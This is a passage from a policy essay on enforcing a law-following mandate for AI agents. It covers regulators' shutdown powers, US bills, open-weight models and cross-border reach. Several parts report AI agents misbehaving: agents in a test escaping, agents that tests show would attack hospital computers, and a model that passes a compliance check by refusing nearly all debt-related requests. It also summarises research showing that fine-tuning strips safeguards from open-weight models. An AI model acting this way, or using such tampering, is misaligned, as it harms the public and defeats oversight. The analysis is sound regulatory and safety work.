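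This division of labour would make it harder to use a shutdown as a bargaining tool. However, the proposed standard of proof is too strict because it requires harm to have begun. If tests show that an agent will attack a hospital's computers when given the chance, a regulator should be able to stop it before it does. A better standard would be serious harm that is under way or imminent.

The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they disclose can trigger a shutdown. But Kessler gave them a reason to cooperate. He told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing models before release. This makes the process largely compulsory in practice, and companies still don't know what result would get a model blocked.

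### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could replace this improvised power with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law, as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Status | Control before release | Power over dangerous models |
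|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | Government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Evaluation, with government staff inside AI companies | Government can block them and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

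The July version of the FRONTIER Act already allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. If the government can block models without binding standards, the main problem of the Fable case could recur, because developers would struggle to know in advance what makes a model dangerous enough to block.

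Under the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme, the regulator would settle more cases before anyone depends on the model. Refusing to approve an unreleased model doesn't disrupt any customers, so the regulator can take its time over the evidence. But if the model is safe, people who would have benefited from it lose out during the wait. The regulator would also still need a withdrawal procedure, because an approved model can turn out to be faulty and developers keep changing their models after release.

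The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside companies, which would give the regulator its own evidence. In June the trigger was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. The three sponsors, including one Republican, had published only an outline on 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

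All three proposals apply to advanced models, so they would be an incomplete basis for enforcing a law-following mandate. The July FRONTIER bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Smaller models can also invent court judgments. None of the current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a state could probably enact its own mandate and withdrawal powers.

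### A faulty model with 5,000 deployers

Suppose 5,000 deployers run agents on Company A's hosted model, and each gives its agent 200 tasks a day. After an update, the agents commit about 100 unlawful acts a day in a million tasks, ten times the earlier hypothetical limit of one per 100,000. Payment demands, which 400 of the deployers send, make up 40,000 of the tasks but account for 92 of the unlawful acts, because the updated model invents court judgments.

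The regulator can require A to block payment demands, return everyone to the previous version, stop accepting new customers, or shut the model down. In tests, the previous version commits one unlawful act per 125,000 tasks, but 250 deployers have agents that no longer work with it.

| Measure | Existing deployers that lose something | Unlawful acts per day afterwards | Lawful tasks stopped per day |
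|---|---|---|---|
| Block payment demands | 400 | 8 | About 40,000 |
| Return to previous version | 250 | About 8 | About 50,000 |
| Stop new customers | None | 100 | None |
| Shut down | 5,000 | 0 | About 1,000,000 |

Blocking payment demands works because the fault is concentrated in them. The remaining 960,000 tasks produce 8 unlawful acts a day, which is within the limit. The regulator would still have to check that agents haven't started making the same threats in messages that the block doesn't classify as payment demands.

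Restoring the previous version is nearly as effective here and keeps debt collection running, but it makes sense only if the update caused the fault. The older version may also have security flaws that the update fixed, so the regulator should run the full set of tests on it first.

Barring new customers from a noncompliant system prevents only a small share of its unlawful acts. If 50 deployers would otherwise join each day, the ban prevents about 465 unlawful acts over 30 days, while the existing agents commit 3,000. The ban is most useful while the regulator is still gathering evidence, because no business loses an agent it already relies on.

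A shutdown would stop all the unlawful acts, but it would be excessive in this case because it would also stop about 10,000 lawful tasks for each unlawful act. It could be justified if the agents were breaking into other companies' computers, the fault affected every function and the previous version had the same fault. Even then, some agents would be in the middle of a job. For example, one might have cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet booked the new one. The shutdown order should let agents hand unfinished work to a person, unless the handover would be dangerous.

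The best response here would be for A to block payment demands in the new version within hours, then offer the 400 affected deployers the previous version for that work. The other 4,600 deployers would notice no change.

### The test, notice and appeal for each measure

The regulator should have to prove more to justify a measure that disrupts more people. A legislature could set the following rules, although the exact periods are debatable.

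| Measure | What the regulator must show | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a function | Logs or tests connect most of the unlawful acts to it | 24 hours | Independent review within five working days, then a court |
| Return to an earlier version | The update caused the fault, and the earlier version passes the same tests | 72 hours, so that deployers can test their agents | The same, and a deployer can ask for more time |
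| Stop new customers | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | None, but written reasons the same day | A court can lift the order, which lapses after 30 days unless the regulator has proved a breach |
| Shut down | Serious harm is under way or imminent, and no smaller measure would prevent it | 48 hours, or none in an emergency | A judge hears the case within 72 hours, and the order lapses after 30 days without new evidence |

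These periods are much shorter than the EU's ordinary ones. If an authority gave A 10 working days to respond and then 15 to correct the model, five weeks would pass and the agents would commit about 3,500 unlawful acts. At the speed of the Fable shutdown, they would commit about 20. The regulator can act against a hosted model first and hear the company soon afterwards, because the developer can switch the model back on if the regulator was wrong. A measure should normally stay in force during the appeal, but the judge should be able to suspend it.

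A developer can't appeal effectively if it doesn't know what it is accused of. Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no specifics and that officials described the evidence to it only verbally. The regulator should give the developer the tests the agent failed, along with the agent's outputs, when it issues the order. If publishing this material would teach criminals how to misuse the model, the regulator can share it in confidence.

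Deployers should also have a right to appeal, since they may know of consequences that neither the regulator nor the developer has considered. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the Fable order eleven days after the shutdown (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later. Ordinary litigation is too slow for a dispute that short.

The order should also state what A must do to restore the function or model. For instance, the repaired model might have to complete 300,000 realistic test tasks without an unlawful act, and the regulator might have five working days to check the result. The regulator should measure how many lawful requests the model refuses. Otherwise, A could pass by making the model refuse nearly every request that mentions a debt, which would still leave its customers without the function.

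## Applying a mandate to open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run on suitable hardware and alter. Company A could block payment demands within hours because every deployer's requests passed through its computers. If A had published the model's weights, each deployer could be running its own copy, and A would have no way to switch those copies off.

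### What publication changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. At that rate, people would download it about 3.5 million more times in the five weeks that the EU's ordinary deadlines can take, although one user may account for many of those downloads. Removing the model from Hugging Face would make it harder to get but would not affect existing copies.

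A developer also cannot see how people use their copies of an open-weight model, so it may never learn that an agent built on the model is breaking the law. If it does learn, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a hosted model, whose developer can fix a fault for everybody at once. The framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models.

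Filters that screen requests and answers don't help much either, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. Law-following behaviour would have to be part of the weights, which other people can train further.

### How long safeguards last

Businesses adapt a model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues write that safeguards against this are much weaker in other researchers' tests than their inventors report. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the safeguards, even the best last for only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.

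*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and alteration, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model's answers most harmful without lowering its score on a general-knowledge test by more than 10%. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. All 21 models, including five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 after the worst alteration. Somebody can therefore remove the safeguards and still have a capable model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which tests six defences, gives a reason to expect this problem to last. The developer cannot change the defence after release, but an attacker can then decide how long to train the model.

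Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has proved more durable than adding safeguards at the end of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about dangerous biology and then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one). The effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related material, more than ten times what those safeguards could withstand. The researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. They concede that 10,000 steps is not a great deal for a determined attacker, though collecting suitable text might be a bigger obstacle. The models could also still use dangerous information in a document they were reading, so filtering offers less protection once an agent can search the web.

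Filtering training data probably can't make an agent law-following. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for removing precise knowledge but not for shaping tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and refusing illegal orders is a similar tendency. A debt-collection agent also has to know what extortion is in order to avoid it. Filtering could support a mandate for the few crimes that require rare technical knowledge, such as making a biological weapon, but not for crimes like fraud and threats, which don't require it.

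Deployers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes has this effect. For example, a gym chain that trained an open-weight model on its old payment reminders might unintentionally make the model more likely to threaten people.

None of these experiments measured obedience to the law, and the models were much smaller than the best open-weight ones. Still, refusing harmful requests is similar enough to refusing illegal orders that a regulator should expect the same weakness. It is less clear how easily further training would remove an agent's reluctance to choose illegal means without being told to.

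### Whom a regulator can reach

| Point of control | Whom the regulator can find | What they can do | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before release | Mostly named companies | Test altered versions, release in stages, delay | Whatever others do after publication |
| Hosting site | The site and sometimes the uploader | Remove a model, keep records, warn downloaders | Copies people have already downloaded or shared elsewhere |
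| Person who alters the model | Those who publish under their own names | Retest, label the changes, withdraw the upload | Anonymous and unpublished alterations |
| Commercial deployer | Almost any firm that serves customers openly | Stop the agent, change models, compensate victims | Criminals and private users |
| Cloud provider | Large companies with billing records | Suspend a deployment that the regulator names | Models that run on private computers |
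| Private holder | Few people, usually through another investigation | Delete copies | Nearly all copies |

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model just before releasing it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release against retraining for harmful purposes. A mandate could require every developer to measure and publish how often its model breaks the law, both as released and after a fixed amount of hostile training. Developers could also give a small group access first and watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models act on signs of dangerous capability earlier than developers of hosted models, because they will have fewer safeguards to fall back on.

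Hosting sites can remove a model quickly once somebody identifies it, but Casper and colleagues report that sites struggle to find the models that violate their policies. Sites host too many models to test thoroughly, and testing how each behaves after alteration takes even more resources. Requiring sites to act on a regulator's notice would therefore be more realistic than requiring them to test every upload. Removed models may reappear under new names, but researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone that one model descends from another, which would help a site find the copies.

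People who alter models include university researchers, hobbyists and criminals. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A duty to label such models would warn honest businesses, though it would not stop criminals from using them. A business that built an agent on a labelled model could hardly claim not to have known that the safeguards were disabled.

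Once a model's weights are published, commercial deployers are the most useful enforcement target, because most are ordinary businesses that a regulator can trace. The Fordham proposal's sample strict-liability duty would apply to them no matter who had altered the model, so they would have good reason to retest it after fine-tuning.

A cloud provider's power to suspend a deployment matters most for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so many users have to rent computers. Suspending deployments does little about smaller models, some of which run on a personal device. Khawam (2026) similarly concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

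Private possession of an illegal model is almost impossible to police without searching people's homes or monitoring their computers. Even if the police found one and ordered its owner to delete it, they could not be sure that no copy remained. A possession offence would mostly add a charge against people the police had already caught doing something else.

### The EU's open-source exemptions

The AI Act has two sets of exemptions for free and open-source AI. Article 2 of the 2024 text exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or come under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. General-purpose models have separate exemptions, which the European Commission (2025) explains in guidelines on the duties of their providers. The provider of an exempt model does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies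 that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is outside the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model free of charge. Licences that limit use to research or require companies with many users to pay don't qualify. The provider also can't charge indirectly, for example by making users buy technical support. The licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly. A provider could therefore forbid some illegal uses and keep the exemption, but it would have to find an offender before it could enforce the licence.

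These exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must reduce large-scale risks throughout the model's life, even though they cannot see most of the copies.

A law-following mandate should not copy the exemption from documentation requirements. A small firm that builds an agent on an exempt model may receive no information about how the developer tested the model, yet could be strictly liable for what the agent does. Publishing the test results alongside the weights would take the developer very little effort.

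### When altering a model makes someone its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who alters a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing operations that trained the original. A common approximation for language models is:

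operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A hobbyist then fine-tunes the whole model on 300 million tokens, the amount used in O'Brien and colleagues' longest test.

- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Threshold of one third: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- Alteration: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) = 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations

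The hobbyist used 0.002% as many operations as the developer, and would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the hobbyist could not find or estimate the developer's figure, the threshold under the guidelines would be a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The alteration used less than 0.4% of the operations needed to reach the lower of these thresholds.

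The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not trigger a provider's duties, so that developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Even those who cross the threshold usually have to document only their changes and the new training data. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

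This approach is reasonable for paperwork but unsuitable for a law-following mandate, because the amount of training is a poor guide to its effect. A few hundred training steps may turn a law-following model into one that breaks the law when told to. A better rule would require anyone who commercially supplies an altered model to repeat the law-following tests, and to take on a developer's duties if the model fails. Hobbyists could not afford the earlier test of 300,000 tasks, so people who publish a model for free might only have to label what they changed.

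### The dispute over release and possession

Some people would let developers publish a capable model only if its safeguards survive alteration. Their main premise is that nobody can contain a model after its release, and others can alter it to bypass its safeguards. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, supports this premise but rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Release is also the last moment at which one identifiable company controls every copy. If the developer is wrong to release the model, the victims will often have nobody to sue.

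The case for acting before release gets stronger as open-weight models improve. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, so if that gap persists, an open-weight model should match it around the turn of the year. The US government got Fable switched off in an evening, but it could not do that to a model whose weights had been published.

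Opponents would place the duties on deployment, because limits on release or possession burden everyone who uses a model lawfully. Tse and colleagues note that some safety research needs direct access to the weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Open weights also help small firms compete, and they let people outside a few rich companies and countries use and study AI. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in when commercial models refused to help.

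Much of the technology industry agrees. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed a letter to this effect by early August. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to these models, partly because they lower costs. These companies have a commercial interest in cheap models, as do their customers.

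Regulating open-weight models also raises constitutional objections in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a state could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

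O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow the law, but they warn in their 2025 article that strict limits on possession could create risks of their own, such as leaving only governments and a few large companies with capable agents. That outcome would conflict with the mandate's most important purpose, which is to restrain governments.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a trade-off that both sides have to accept, which is that a policy that decentralises AI may make enforcement harder. How much openness a state should give up depends on what the safeguard is meant to prevent. A rule that every model must keep its safeguards after alteration would amount to a ban for now, because none of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested would qualify. That is too much openness to give up to prevent false payment demands, which people can also write themselves and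 which regulators can pursue through the firms that send them. The rule is easier to defend for abilities that could kill thousands of people, because a single copy of a model could be enough to cause that harm and developers can at least partly comply through filtering.

For other models, a legislature could require developers to run tests and publish the results, but set no pass mark for altered versions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour (a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions) for open weights. Under a mandate, the conditions could include tests on altered versions and a staged release. A developer that met them would not be liable for what others later did to its model.

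### A hobbyist's model in a commercial agent

Suppose Company F publishes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation under a free licence. A hobbyist fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens to make it more persistent in negotiations, and uploads it to a hosting site under a nickname. The training also unintentionally removes the model's safeguard against inventing court judgments. Company G, which has five employees, downloads the altered model, connects it to email and sells it to 400 landlords as a rent-collection agent. One of the agents falsely tells a tenant in the EU that bailiffs will come on Friday.

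| | What the AI Act requires now | What a regulator could order under a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Company F | A copyright policy and a summary of training data | Publish tests of altered versions and warn users about the fault |
| Hobbyist | Probably nothing | Withdraw the upload and hand over training records |
| Hosting site | No provider's duties | Remove the altered model, preserve the uploader's details and warn downloaders |
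| Company G | Make the agent disclose that it is an AI | Stop all 400 deployments, replace the model, retest and compensate the tenant |
| Landlords | Little | Stop using the agent |

F's model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, so F can use the open-source exemptions. The hobbyist's alteration is far below the threshold for becoming a provider, and it may also fall outside the rules because they cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Under the guidelines, a model's provider is whoever develops and uploads it, not the hosting site. G is the provider of the finished agent, but rent collection, like debt collection, probably does not make an agent high-risk. G's main duty under the Act is therefore to tell tenants that they are dealing with an AI.

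Under the sample duties, G would be strictly liable for a proven henchman even though the hobbyist caused the fault, while F would be liable only if it had been careless before release. The hobbyist's liability is less clear, because the sample duty covers people who develop an agent and the hobbyist only altered a model. A legislature should say whether altering a model counts as developing an agent, as the AI LEAD Act does by defining developers to include people who substantially modify a system. A landlord who kept using the agent after a warning from the regulator would be knowingly using a henchman.

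G can carry out the order within a day if the agents run on its servers. If it has installed them on the landlords' computers, it has to disable them remotely or ask each landlord to stop using them. A mandate could require commercial suppliers to keep the ability to disable their agents remotely, even when they build on a model that its developer can't disable. If G ignored the order, the regulator could go to the cloud provider that rents it the servers.

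The regulator would need a copy of the weights from G to link the three versions of the model. It could then compare them with F's original and the hobbyist's upload. The hosting site might supply the hobbyist's email address, but that might not lead to a name.

The regulator could stop all 400 landlords' agents by dealing with one small firm. But if the altered model was downloaded 2,000 times before the site removed it, the regulator would still not know who made the other 1,999 downloads, or whether anyone was using those copies to collect rent.

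## Reaching agents developed abroad

The regulator could stop all 400 landlords' agents only because Company G, which supplied them, was within its reach. Suppose Company H sells landlords a similar agent over the internet from another country, and has almost no staff or assets in the landlords' country.

The landlords' country can still pass a law that covers H. Under international law, a state may generally regulate conduct abroad that has serious effects at home, although states dispute how far this goes. But its power to enforce such a law mostly ends at its border. Inspectors cannot search H's offices or freeze its foreign bank accounts without help from H's own government. Courts in many countries will help a private claimant collect compensation awarded by a foreign court, but will not collect a foreign government's fines. A cheated tenant might therefore have a better chance of collecting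 money from H than the regulator would, if the sum were large enough to justify hiring lawyers in two countries.

### Local footholds

Enforcement against H has to go through somebody or something inside the country.

| Foothold | What a regulator or court can do | How H can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Order payment firms to stop passing on customers' money | Take payment through another company |
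| Users | Warn them, and penalise those who knowingly keep using a henchman | Find customers who don't mind the risk |
| Assets | Freeze accounts or seize servers | Keep nothing valuable in the country |
| Representative | Serve legal papers and demand documents | Appoint nobody |
| App stores | Ask or order them to remove the app | Offer the agent on a website |
| Network access | Order internet providers to block H's addresses | Change addresses, or rely on users to disguise their location |
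| Deployers in the country | Stop their agents or fine them | Sell only to consumers |

Deployers are usually the best target for enforcing a law-following mandate on agents developed abroad, as they are for open-weight models. Blocking network access is the crudest method because it can also cut off unrelated services that share H's addresses.

The threat of losing customers matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose H has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, so that a fine of 3% could reach €60 million. It holds only €500,000 of assets in the landlords' country and makes €4 million a year in profit there. If H refuses to pay, the regulator can seize the assets and bar H from the market for five years, which would cost it €20.5 million. H would therefore pay a fine only if it were below that amount. A country where H had the same assets but a tenth of the profits could collect only about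 €2.5 million. Small countries therefore gain most from enforcing a mandate together, as EU members can.

### Whom the AI Act covers outside the EU

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, with the 2026 amendments) covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union". Importers and distributors have duties too, but a company that sells a hosted agent directly to customers doesn't need an importer or distributor.

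The rule about output stops companies from avoiding the Act by running a system elsewhere and sending only the results to Europe. For example, if a gym chain in Lyon hired a firm in India to run its debt-collection agent, the Act would cover the Indian firm, but the firm would have few obligations unless the agent were high-risk.

It is less clear whether the Act applies when output reaches the EU by accident. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" there, but Article 2 does not mention intention. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) considers this difference material. Suppose an American debt collector's agent emails an American who has moved to Lisbon without telling anyone. Article 2 read literally covers the collector, but the preamble suggests that it shouldn't. EU data protection law is narrower, since it applies to a company with no EU establishment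 only if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour.

As a middle course, a mandate could cover only foreign companies that intended their agents to deal with people in the country or should have expected them to. This would exclude a debt collector that had no reason to expect its agent to contact someone there, but include one that never asked where its debtors lived.

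Two exemptions in Article 2 would weaken a law-following mandate. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. If the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July had broken into a company in Paris, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover them. The Act also exempts foreign authorities that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU, if their country adequately protects fundamental rights. Supporters of a mandate want it most in policing, so a legislature should not copy this exemption without checking what those authorities' agents do.

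### Authorised representatives in the EU

Article 54 of the AI Act gives the authorities a way to reach foreign developers of general-purpose models. Before placing a model on the EU market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative established there. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance. The Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. The European Commission's *Article 22* sets a similar duty for foreign providers of high-risk systems.

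If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could alert the Office to a problem it would otherwise have missed, but it also removes the provider's local contact just as an investigation begins. A law-following mandate should keep the duty to report and require the representative to continue receiving legal papers until the provider appoints a successor.

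Article 54 doesn't require the representative to have money or to pay the provider's fines, so a single lawyer could represent one of the world's largest AI companies. Regulators could obtain documents through that lawyer, but they could collect penalties from a provider with no EU assets only if a legislature required a bond or made the representative liable for part of the fine. Liable representatives would charge more and examine their clients more carefully, and some small foreign developers would find nobody willing to represent them.

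### The AI LEAD Act's list of agents

Title IV of the AI LEAD Act, the American product liability bill, would require a foreign developer to designate an "agent for service of process", a person who accepts legal papers on the developer's behalf, before making an AI system available in the United States. The developer would send the Attorney General the agent's written acceptance, along with both parties' full legal names and addresses, and report any change within 15 days.

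A developer that designates no agent could not deploy any AI system in the country, according to *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill. The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce the ban and would keep a public list of designated agents.

The list would help people with small claims most. The former gym member who lost $900 could not sensibly pay to have papers translated and delivered abroad, a process that can take months. With the list, she could find an American name and address in a few minutes. As with a register of AI agents, a missing entry would be easy to prove. Businesses could check the list before buying, and would have good reason to, since they might have to stand in for a developer that the court can't reach.

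The list would not help her identify the developer, because it names companies and their representatives but not their AI systems. If H ignored the lawsuit, the court could rule against H by default, but she might then have to ask a court in H's country to enforce the judgment. The U.S. Senate bill doesn't require foreign developers to keep any money in the United States. It also doesn't say that designating a representative means accepting the jurisdiction of American courts, so H could still dispute jurisdiction. A developer with many American customers would probably lose that argument, but one that had published a free model on a foreign website might win it.

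An injunction is similarly weak if H ignores it. The bill doesn't specify whether app stores, cloud companies or payment firms would have to help enforce one. A mandate should require them to, because H may never obey and these companies can cut it off within hours.

The bill's wording on who can serve as an agent also needs fixing. It requires a "permanent resident of the United States", which in immigration law usually means a foreigner with the right to stay, but Congress presumably wants to include citizens. Congress should also decide whether a company can serve, as specialist firms already do for American corporations.

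### What happened to DeepSeek

The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot gained millions of users in January 2025, soon tested several of these ways of reaching a foreign developer. Authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany took action against the company under data-protection law. Regulators enforcing a law-following mandate would face the same difficulty of controlling a service run from abroad.

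Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked two DeepSeek companies how they used personal data. It gave them 20 days to answer, according to Fortune's *Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2025). The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory" in its announcement of 30 January, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025). On the day the reply arrived, it ordered the companies to limit their processing of Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. The order covers everyone in the country, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The "DeepSeek" Case and the Risks to Personal Data* explains.

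The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores when the Garante issued its order. D'Ottavio describes the order as definitive in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, meaning that it has no end date and remains binding unless the authority or a court lifts it. Neither seems to have announced doing so.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation. In February 2025 DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, appointed a local representative and agreed to suspend new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed available. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and that a Chinese company in the same group as TikTok's owner had received the text of their prompts. DeepSeek changed its practices and the app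 returned to Korean stores on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension.

Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act. The companies had to examine the report, but the commissioner had not ordered them to remove the app. It is unclear whether either company removed it.

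The authorities had little direct power over DeepSeek, so the outcome depended largely on whether it wanted to stay in the market and on how Apple and Google handled its app in their stores. App stores can stop new downloads quickly, but they don't control websites or copies already on people's phones. South Korea's result suggests a temporary suspension works well when the company has something to gain from returning and knows how to fix the problem.

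A regulator enforcing a law-following mandate would probably find it harder to get a result like South Korea's. DeepSeek could stop sending data to another company without changing its model, whereas an agent that breaks the law may need retraining. DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them after a block. An Italian company that runs those weights on its own computers avoids the privacy problem because it sends no data to China. However, the company's copy would still have any tendency to commit fraud that the original model had.

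### China's draft export controls

A developer's home country can also control technology exports. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The commerce ministry classifies 23 of them as AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

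Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers in another country, though it could get an automatic licence for lower-risk arrangements such as using its own overseas cloud. It would not need permission to offer the same model to users abroad through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba continue expanding abroad. Technology already made public in open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

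The list is not yet final, but since 16 October companies have had to register before selling any of the 40 technologies abroad, licensing them for foreign use or passing control of them to a foreign owner. They must give the recipient, the country, the technology's purpose and its expected price. 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a republished commentary from a state-linked outlet, reports that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, completed registration within a week.

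These records would help a foreign regulator find out who had received a model, but China has no obvious reason to share them. The draft could also make foreign inspection harder because it restricts running copies of Chinese agents on local computers, which is how a regulator would learn most about them. The draft does not restrict access through an API, but such access leaves the model on machines that the regulator cannot examine.

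The draft is an export control and does not require agents to obey any country's laws. China says its aims include preventing misuse of AI. But the draft shows how a developer's home government can affect a mandate elsewhere, as did the American order against Anthropic's models in June, which covered every foreign customer.

### An agent under several countries' laws

Suppose Company H is based in China and runs its debt-collection agent on its own servers in Singapore. Company J, a debt collector with its head office in Canada, rents the agent. One of J's managers, who works in Mexico, tells the agent to recover $2,000 from a man in France. The agent considers writing to the man's employer.

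A law-following agent has to know which country's law to follow. The legislature could choose the law of the place where the user gives the order, where the deployer has its head office, or where the agent's action affects somebody. The national rules in the table are invented.

| Connecting rule | Law that applies | Letter to the employer | Messages after the man pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's location | Mexico | Allowed | No rule |
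| Deployer's seat | Canada | Allowed after a written warning | J must keep them for five years |
| Place of effect | France | Forbidden | J must delete them |

The user's location is the weakest basis. J could avoid a strict law by moving one manager, and an agent that works for weeks without supervision may have no user giving orders when it acts. The man in France also has no connection with Mexico and no reason to expect Mexican law to govern what a debt collector may do to him.

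If the deployer's seat determines which mandate applies, J has one set of rules to learn and its home regulator has one company to inspect. This works well for honest companies with customers in many countries. But a company could move its head office to whichever country had the weakest mandate, and the people its agents dealt with elsewhere would suffer the consequences.

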